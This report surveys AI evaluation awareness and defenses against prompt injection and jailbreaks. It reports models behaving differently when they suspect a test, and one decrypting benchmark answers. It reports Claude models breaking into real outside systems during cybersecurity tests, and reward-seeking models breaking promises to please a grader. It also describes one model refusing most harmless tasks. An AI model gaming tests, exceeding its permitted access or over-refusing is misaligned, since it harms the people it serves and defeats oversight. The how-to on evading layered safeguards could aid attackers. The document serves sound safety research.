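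A small experiment in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) measured how models' behavior changes when they are told they are being tested. The task gave models an easy way to cheat, and in half of the experiment the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 had also cheated far less than any other model on peralice's wider set of tests, and some of that apparent honesty may have come from recognizing the tests.

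Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model was supposed to find obscure facts on the web but identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers.

### Making a model less aware

Testers can try to make a test more realistic, or they can interfere with the model's ability to notice the test. To interfere in this way, researchers compare the model's internal activity on prompts that suggest a test with its activity on prompts that suggest a real user. They then add the difference to the model's activity while it works, a technique called steering.

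Hua and colleagues tried this in 2025 on a model they had trained to write code in a particular style only when it recognized a test. After steering, the model wrote code as it would for a real user, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. Li and colleagues cite similar experiments on other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7, in which suppressing awareness of being tested changed behavior relevant to safety, which means that awareness was affecting those models' test results.

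Steering is a crude tool, though. Heidari and colleagues steered four open models towards recognising tests, and most of them mentioned tests more often. Steering the other way had little effect, because the models seldom mentioned tests without steering. At some steering strengths, one model stopped answering. If a steered model misbehaves, testers therefore have to work out whether steering revealed its real tendencies or damaged it.

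### When models took reality for a test

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered the first three, and the company found the fourth in August. One outside partner built all the tests. In each test, the model had to get a secret from a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is normal for such tests.

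| Model | What it did | What it took its targets to be |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organization's system after its own target shut down | Other contestants' targets inside a replica of the internet |
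| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user data and deleted an account | A real company taking part in the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over an outside machine with a password it had found, after failing to abandon its task | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. It changed its view after an experiment in which it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that it was dealing with real systems for only 1% of its actions.

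The investigators also restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to uploading the package, and made its environment look more real. This raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the change. Only a message stating outright that the host was on the public internet made it abandon that route every time, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

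Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of this made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction cut it to zero. The internal research model stopped unprompted when it recognized a real company's name. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so it may have stopped by chance the first time.

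Mythos 5 and the internal research model mistook reality for a test and behaved worse, whereas people usually worry that a model will recognize a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic suspects that models assume they are in a simulation when unsure because so much of their training takes place in one. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website wasn't real. It was right about those websites, but a model that thinks anything is allowed in a simulation is unsafe whenever it mistakes reality for one.

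The same confusion makes it hard to test for the problem. Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model described at least part of the setting as fake, this time correctly. The newer models are probably safer, since they were less likely to do serious harm even when they had decided that the setting was fake. But these figures can't show how often they would do serious harm on the real internet.

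Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, and no sign that the models coordinated with one another or had goals beyond their tasks. The models were reckless, which is different from behaving well while waiting for a chance to do harm. This is Anthropic's own finding, but the company has given METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, access to the transcripts and to its staff for a separate investigation. The finding doesn't cover a fifth incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorized actions.

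Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behavior this severe. In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and better behaved than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, including one trained to give up when a task had no legitimate solution. It released the other, which employees found more usable, because its alignment tests showed only a small difference between them. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. None of its tests had combined mixed evidence about whether the situation was real with a cybersecurity task that had no permitted solution. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

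### Models that side with their grader

A model's test results can mislead people even if it isn't planning a betrayal, because it may simply have learned to seek high scores from whatever grades its work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call such a model a reward-seeker in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that shares the developers' aims, so ordinary tests can't distinguish the two.

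Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model sided with the grader or with OpenAI's leadership by changing what it believed each of them wanted. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. A model that sided with the leadership would break the promise more often after training on the second set, and one that sided with the grader would break it more often after training on the first.

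The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

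Putting the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a model may recognize that as a test and tailor its answer to what the testers seem to want, as the team saw GPT-5.5 do. Training on documents avoids this problem but can have side effects. Both sets of documents made the earlier version break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they drew its attention to honesty.

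The results show that a developer could get excellent test scores from a model whose good behavior depends on a grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues expect such a model to be least reliable where no grader is present, or where the grader can be fooled. If the model became too powerful for anyone to correct, it might have no further reason to please a grader. The results don't show how the released o3 behaves, since OpenAI gave that model safety training.

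### Testing the tests with planted flaws

Researchers can check whether a test detects a flaw by running it on a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have that flaw. Højmark and colleagues' method registered the difference between an open OpenAI model and a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The trained version's behavior shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

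Anthropic used a model organism in the same way when it simulated the attack on Hugging Face. Its eight ordinary models never carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had trained to exploit flawed graders did so in 38% of runs. This showed that the simulation could detect a model willing to attack. Without that result, Anthropic could not have ruled out that the simulation was too difficult or gave no model a reason to attack. The result also suggests that rewarding this kind of cheating in training makes such attacks more likely.

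Methods that work on planted flaws may fail on unplanned ones. Researchers usually plant a flaw with brief extra training, which may leave it fairly simple and separate from the rest of the model. An unplanned flaw can develop throughout training and be tied up with useful habits such as persistence. Testers also know roughly what they planted, whereas nobody at Anthropic was looking for a model that would reason its way into attacking real companies after hours of failure. Developers also fix the flaws their tests reveal, so those left in a released model tend to be the ones the tests are worst at finding.

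Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a serious flaw, and an audit that never raises a false alarm finds 90% of planted flaws. If the audit also finds 90% of unplanned flaws, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw to about 1.1%. If it finds only 30% of unplanned flaws, the chance is still about 7.2%. Experiments with planted flaws can't establish which detection rate is right for unplanned ones.

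Anthropic uses such experiments as one part of a larger argument. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) claims, based on Anthropic's experience with deliberately bad training, that severe hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". The report reaches "very unlikely" only by adding Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained the current ones, and its alignment tests. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

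### Reading a model's internal states

A model's internal activity might warn testers even when its words and actions mislead them. Heidari and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness inside six open models. They computed an internal signal from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. In the best layer of each model, the signal ranked tests and real conversations correctly more than 70% of the time, but in some other layers it did no better than chance.

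At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no hint that the model was being tested, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would. The correlation was always below 0.19, and for most of the models it was no stronger than a randomly chosen signal would have given. Models may often recognize a test without mentioning it, so testers who rely on the models' answers would miss most cases. Or the signal may measure something else that differs between tests and ordinary chat, such as their subject matter.

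Readings of Mythos 5's internal activity gave a partial warning. When Anthropic released the model in June, the company reported that it sometimes took reckless actions for a user and that its internal activity showed it was aware of crossing a line. The readings identified the right kind of failure but did not show how far the model would go.

After the incidents, Anthropic examined Mythos 5 again with a tool that describes internal activity in plain English. The model had called its environment simulated at 234 points in its reasoning. At 44 of these (19%), the tool's output described the environment as real. A second tool found signs of uncertainty in 11.6% of the places it checked in such passages, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Anthropic regards both results as only weak evidence that the model doubted what it was saying, partly because the first tool's descriptions are sometimes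 made up.

Differences this small would make a poor alarm. Suppose a model hides a doubt in 1% of passages, and an alarm goes off for 11.6% of those passages and 8.2% of the rest. Only about 1.4% of the alarms would be correct, which is little better than choosing passages at random. Even a weak signal could still help investigators choose which transcripts to read first.

Usually only the developer can measure a hosted model's internal activity, so outsiders have to rely on the developer's account of the readings. The developer has to use weaker models and planted flaws to learn what a dangerous reading looks like, because nobody has recorded the internal activity of an AI that could take over and intended to.

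## Designs that do not depend on knowing the attack

Designers can protect an AI system by making some harms impossible or unlikely whatever the attacker does, just as a bank clerk who has no key to the vault can't be tricked into opening it. They don't need to know the attack in advance, but they do need to know things such as which actions the system needs or which information it can trust. If they are wrong about these, the design can fail the first time it meets a new adversary, like any other safeguard.

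### Limiting what the system can do

Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, giving each person or program only the access the job requires. A customer service agent that looks up orders doesn't need the ability to issue refunds. If it lacks that ability, no message from a customer can make it issue one.

The principle matters a great deal for AI agents, because they read emails and web pages that strangers wrote and can also act for the user. The adversary is usually an outsider who plants instructions in that text, an attack called prompt injection. Filters try to recognize the planted instructions, but Nasr and colleagues broke most of the published filters they tested. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that doesn't depend on recognizing them: once an agent has read untrusted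 input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any harmful action.

One of the strictest designs gives the agent a fixed list of permitted actions and never shows it the results. A chatbot, for example, might only be able to send a link to the customer's last order or open the password page.

A looser design lets the agent use what it reads, but only after it has committed to a plan. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent plans to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss. Text an attacker planted in the calendar can't add a second email or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

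In another design, a separate model reads each document and can only answer a fixed question, such as whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but can't use it to send instructions to the agent that collects the answers.

*AutoDojo* (2026) points out that defenses like these don't have to recognize an injection, but they do need a clear specification of what the agent is supposed to do. Such a specification is easy to write for an agent that looks up orders, but much harder for an assistant whose user says "deal with my inbox".

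How much a restriction helps also depends on the adversary. If ordinary software outside the model enforces the list of permitted actions, the list limits the model even when the model is the adversary. It does little against a user who wants dangerous information, because the harm is in the answer and the list has to permit answering questions. The nearest equivalent against such a user is to filter the dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

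### CaMeL

The best-studied system of this kind is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). It uses two language models. The first receives the user's request but not the untrusted material, and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the untrusted material and returns information from it, such as a summary or an address, but can't use tools.

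Ordinary software then runs the program. It passes the second model's answers from step to step without showing them to the first model, and it records where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it checks those records against a set of rules. One rule might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

Suppose a stranger's email tells the agent to forward the whole mailbox. The email may fool the second model, but that model cannot send anything, and the first model finished writing the program before either model read the email.

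Other researchers have since tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. With no attack, however, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the SecureClaw system. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's software for the comparison, which may have lowered CaMeL's score.

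In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks and compared it with their own system, Randori, which also tracks where data came from. The table shows their results with GPT-5.2 as the underlying model.

| System | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rule checks off | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, rule checks on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
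| Randori | 75% | 2 of 432 |

The checks reduced CaMeL's usefulness by almost half and stopped at most one more attack. About two-thirds of the attacks in this test needed an action that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, so separating the two models was usually enough to stop them. But the checks matter in the cases a real attacker would concentrate on, where the program already contains the action the attacker wants, such as a payment, and the attacker only has to change the details.

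Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from can't prevent this attack, because the user told the agent to obey an untrusted document. Randori can block the attack if it never treats such data as trusted, but then it can't make the legitimate payment either. According to Garby and colleagues, Debenedetti's team met the same problem and placed it outside CaMeL's threat model.

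The tracking software can also have faults. Garby and colleagues found two ways for secret information to escape CaMeL's tracking. They built Randori on a system with computer-checked proofs that rule out this class of fault unless a programmer deliberately grants an exception.

### Reducing the cost of restriction

Some of the lost usefulness comes from the models rather than the design. *Can CaMeLs Talk* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on multi-step professional tasks, without CaMeL's rule checks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the first model had to write the whole program before any model had read the data, whereas an ordinary agent can change its plan when it finds something unexpected.

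*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, which labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and hides it from the planning model only when seeing it would restrict what the agent may do next. With its rules on, FIDES stopped every real attack in AgentDojo. Averaged over the four kinds of task, it completed about 50% of harmless tasks with GPT-4o, compared with about 42% for an ordinary agent under comparable rules and about 84% for one with no rules. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under rules grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

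Looser restrictions let agents complete more harmless tasks but also let more attacks through. Progent limits an agent's privileges without separating the planning model from untrusted data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a fall in the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with Progent. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, Progent completed 59 harmless tasks, twice as many as CaMeL, but at least 20 attacks succeeded against it.

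A restriction that works for one agent may not work for several agents together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of some job applicants. After an attack, it also emailed the summary to an outsider. The coordinating agent treated text from a database as untrusted, but then included that text in its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated those instructions as trusted.

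The team fixed this by keeping instructions and data in separate channels whenever one agent calls another. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the new channels. The 0% result alone is weak evidence, because attacks on GPT-5.5 also failed every time with no protection, and the team warns that stronger adaptive attacks might have succeeded. The design itself is better evidence, because it leaves untrusted text no route into an agent's instructions.

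Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder to restrict because the planning model has to prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and windows that may or may not be open. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that such a plan needed about 40 points where the program chooses what to do next, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo. The paper's version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

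An attacker couldn't add new actions to these plans, but could mislead the model that reads the screen to make the program take a harmful path already in the plan. For example, if the plan includes closing any cookie notice, the agent might mistake a malicious advertisement for one and click it. A plan that covers more situations is more useful but gives an attacker more paths to choose from.

### Proofs of robustness

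Ideally, a developer would have a proof that no attack of a certain kind can work, including attacks that nobody has tried. The best-known way to get such a proof for large image classifiers is randomized smoothing. Earlier researchers had proposed the method, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for it.

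The developer makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and labels them all with an existing classifier. The most common label is the answer. If an attacker changes the picture slightly, most of the noisy copies still look much the same, so a large majority for one label can't disappear.

Let *p* be the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, *q* the share that get the runner-up, and *σ* the strength of the noise. The answer stays the same for any change to the picture smaller than

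*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. With *σ* = 0.5, *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, *R* is about 0.64. To measure a change, the developer squares the change in every pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adds up the squares and takes the square root. An attacker limited to 0.64 could change one value by 0.64, or a thousand values by about 0.02 each.

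The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to very large ones. Smoothing reduces accuracy and takes more computing time. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier labeled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly, and for 49% it was both correct and provably safe from any change smaller than 0.5. Protection against changes up to 3 required more noise, which lowered these figures to 44% and 12%. The developer also has to estimate *p* and *q* from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with very high confidence but not with certainty.

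Cohen and colleagues also proved that the guarantee can't extend beyond *R*, because for every larger change, some classifier with the same *p* and *q* would give a different answer. The developer no longer needs to know the attack, but must assume that the attacker will make only changes that are small by this measure. Fog like that in Kang and colleagues' tests can change the pixels by far more than *R* and still leave the picture easy for a person to recognize.

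### Attempts at proofs for language models

Text has no equally natural measure of a small change. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning intact. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that developers also can't add bell-curve noise to words, and proposes randomly removing parts of the prompt instead.

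SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether to answer. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always stops working once enough of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested this assumption on two small open models and found that it rarely holds. The attack success rate falls gradually as more characters change. In one fitted curve, about 10% of attacks still work after ten changes, and the rate levels off at about 4%.

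The new guarantee is more realistic than the old one because it allows for some attacks surviving. But a developer has to measure how many survive by testing known attacks, so the guarantee again depends on knowing the attack. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense during the attack.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a step that repairs the altered text before the model reads it. Let *α* be the chance that the model refuses one altered copy of a harmful prompt. They prove that a vote among *N* copies will refuse the prompt with probability at least 1 − *ε* if

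*α* ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/*ε*) / 2*N*).

With ten copies, a 95% guarantee requires the model to refuse each copy at least 89% of the time. With a hundred copies, 62% is enough. The theorem correctly shows that voting can make a fairly reliable refusal very reliable, but a new attack could lower *α*, the rate at which the model refuses each copy, too far for this to work. If *α* falls below one half, adding copies helps the attacker because it makes a majority for answering more likely.

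### What the impossibility results rule out

Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tried to prove that complete protection is impossible. *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to the safeguards on AI models and concludes that no policy will stop every harmful prompt.

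The proof concerns the shortest program that prints a given prompt. Suppose a checker could prove, for some forbidden prompt, that every program that prints it is longer than *n*. Someone could then write a program that searches all possible proofs for such a prompt and prints the first one it finds. Writing down *n* takes only about log₂ *n* binary digits, so for a large enough *n* this program would be shorter than *n*, which contradicts the proof it found. So every checker fails to prove some true statements of this kind.

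This type of argument is well established, but Vassilev's conclusion about harmful prompts doesn't follow from it. A safeguard can block a prompt without proving anything about the shortest program that prints it. A filter that refuses every prompt lets nothing harmful through, although it is useless. Determined attackers can probably get past a useful filter today in most cases, but the evidence for this comes from experiments rather than Gödel's theorems.

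*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies on Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no single procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behavior has some property, such as never doing a certain kind of harm. The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, or writing programs in a way that makes such proofs possible. Garby and colleagues wrote the software that runs Randori in this way.

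A gatekeeper that never admits an unsafe program has to turn away some safe ones because, as the title of a November 2026 paper puts it, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) survey such theorems in *Impossibility Results in AI* and conclude that some rule out a 100% guarantee of security, and that some are too specific or assume too much to apply widely. Developers rarely need a perfect guarantee for every possible system, so strong safeguards are still worth pursuing, though they will probably sacrifice some usefulness.

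### Layers with a shared blind spot

Developers who combine several safeguards don't need to know which one will stop a new attack, but they assume that the safeguards miss different attacks.

Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks let only 0.1% through if their misses are independent. Now suppose that half of each layer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. That blind spot lets 5% of attacks through no matter how many layers there are. Each layer also misses 5 of the other 95 in every hundred, or about 5.3%, so

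0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%

of attacks get through in total. This is 50 times the figure for independent layers, and almost all of it comes from the blind spot. A fourth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference.

An adversary who discovers the blind spot can succeed far more than 5% of the time by using it in every attack. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2026) found that layered classifiers that stopped ordinary attacks were much weaker against attacks designed with the layers in mind.

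Developers can look for shared blind spots by running the same attacks against each layer separately. If two layers each miss 100 attacks out of 1,000 and their failures are independent, about 10 attacks should get past both. In the example above, about 53 would. The test can reveal a shared weakness, but a good result applies only to the attacks tested, and the layers may still share a weakness to a new attack.

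Layers that work in different ways are therefore better. Two classifiers trained on similar examples are likely to miss the same attacks. A classifier and a limit on what an agent can do are less likely to fail against the same attack, because disguising a request doesn't give the agent a tool it lacks. Using different kinds of layers takes more engineering work, and each layer may also block some harmless requests that the others would allow.

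### Safety margins

Engineers design a bridge to carry much more than its expected load, partly because they can't foresee every load or every flaw in the steel. Anthropic gives its classifiers a similar safety margin by also blocking requests that are close to dangerous, so a new jailbreak has to make a dangerous request look clearly safe, not just slightly less suspicious.

This replaces knowledge of the attack with an assumption that a disguised request will still look somewhat dangerous to the classifier. The cost is false alarms, which can far outnumber the attacks because most users mean no harm. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous:

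| Setting | Dangerous requests missed, per million requests | Harmless requests blocked, per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin: misses 10% of dangerous requests, blocks 0.1% of harmless ones | 10 | 1,000 |
| Wide margin: misses 1% of dangerous requests, blocks 2% of harmless ones | 1 | 20,000 |

The wide margin stops nine more dangerous requests and blocks about 19,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 2,100 for each extra dangerous request stopped. That is a good trade if the nine requests could help someone cause a pandemic, but not if they would produce insults. These figures are invented, but a developer could make the same comparison with measured ones. McKenzie and colleagues consider refusing 15% of harmless requests impractical for most purposes.

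A wide margin can also block work that only looks like an attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Fable 5 refused 52 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks when nobody was attacking it. That count presumably covers several configurations, because the model completed 67 of the tasks in one of them. The researchers suspect that the model detected features of a prompt-injection test and refused more often as a result. Real users may see fewer refusals, but defenders whose job is to study attacks would often be refused, as they were after Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5.

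A margin fails when an attack moves a request further than the designers allowed for. An adversary might split a dangerous project into questions that each look ordinary, and a classifier that judges one question at a time could pass them all, however cautious its setting. Margins also tend to shrink, because false alarms annoy people who can complain, while the attacks that a wide margin prevented are mostly invisible. A developer that has seen no disaster will therefore feel pressure to narrow the margin.

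### Stopping when something looks wrong

Many machines are built to stop when they fail. A train's brakes come on if they lose the air pressure that holds them off, so a broken hose stops the train. An AI system can refuse to act, or hand over to a person, when it meets a situation that its designers didn't prepare for. This requires no knowledge of the attack, but it works only if stopping is safe and the system detects that something is wrong.

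Stopping is usually safe for a chatbot, but it may not be for an agent that has moved half of a company's records to a new database or one that controls medical equipment. Designers can reduce the disruption by stopping only the suspicious action. When FIDES blocks an action that breaks a rule, it notifies the planning model, which can often finish the task another way.

Noticing the problem is harder. A developer can train a detector on ordinary inputs, without any examples of attacks, and have it flag anything that looks very different by its own measure. But an adversary who can learn how the detector responds can try to defeat it like any other classifier, by searching for a harmful input that it treats as ordinary. Vassilev notes that some harmful prompts are already polite and statistically unremarkable.

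Adding a second check doesn't necessarily solve this. Foerster and colleagues had their computer-using agent compare the picture on the screen with the web page's code, and had another model check the result. They could still construct attacks in which the picture, the code and the other model's check all appeared legitimate.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs also raises false alarms when no one is attacking, because people constantly bring new slang, new software and new scientific results to a popular model, and nearly all of it is harmless. If unusual inputs stop the system, an adversary can disrupt a business by sending them on purpose.

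The train's brakes avoid most of these problems because they come on whenever the signal holding them off stops. An AI system can work the same way if each consequential action needs a permission that the adversary can't easily forge. OpenAI's halt system does this for research jobs, and CaMeL's rule checks do something similar for an agent's actions. The designer must then decide in advance what to permit, which brings back the difficulty of specifying what the system is for, but if the designer forgets a case, the system refuses an action instead of taking a harmful one.

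### What a safety case should say about unknown attacks

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, such as "no outsider can make this agent send money", breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each.

A safety case can't list attacks that nobody has thought of, but it can sort harms by how much they depend on the attack. Consider an agent that reads a company's email:

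- *Sending money.* The agent has no access to payments, so no email can make it pay anyone. This holds for every attack on the agent, as long as it has no indirect route to the payment system either.
- *Leaking customer records.* A rule prevents the agent from sending records outside the company. This holds for new attacks too, but only if the software labels the records correctly and enforces the rule without gaps.
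- *Writing a misleading summary.* An outsider's email can influence the summary, and nothing in the design prevents that. The company has to rely on filters, tests and the good sense of whoever reads it.

For the first two harms, the case should list every assumption and who has checked it, because any new attack that succeeds will do so by breaking one. It should also list the parties the design assumes are trustworthy. CaMeL, for instance, assumes that the user and the planning model are trustworthy, so evidence that it stops outsiders does not show that it would stop a malicious user or a misaligned planner.

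For harms like the third, the developer needs to estimate how often new attacks will succeed, how long each will go unnoticed, and how much damage it could do before someone stops it. Past experience is a better guide than a clean test result. A developer that met four new kinds of attack last year shouldn't assume there will be none next year. If the estimate multiplies the miss rates of several layers, the developer also has to give evidence that the layers don't tend to miss the same attacks.

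The case should name the events that would make it outdated, such as a more capable model, a new tool for the agent, or a successful attack on a similar system. If one of these happened, the developer would have to suspend the system or limit its use until somebody had reviewed the argument.

NIST advises organizations to keep searching for new attacks, keep updating their guardrails, and limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. A safety case can rely on that advice only if the organization could survive the first successful attack. Otherwise, the developer has to show in the safety case that the system lacks the means to cause the harm, and if the developer can't, the system shouldn't have access to those means.
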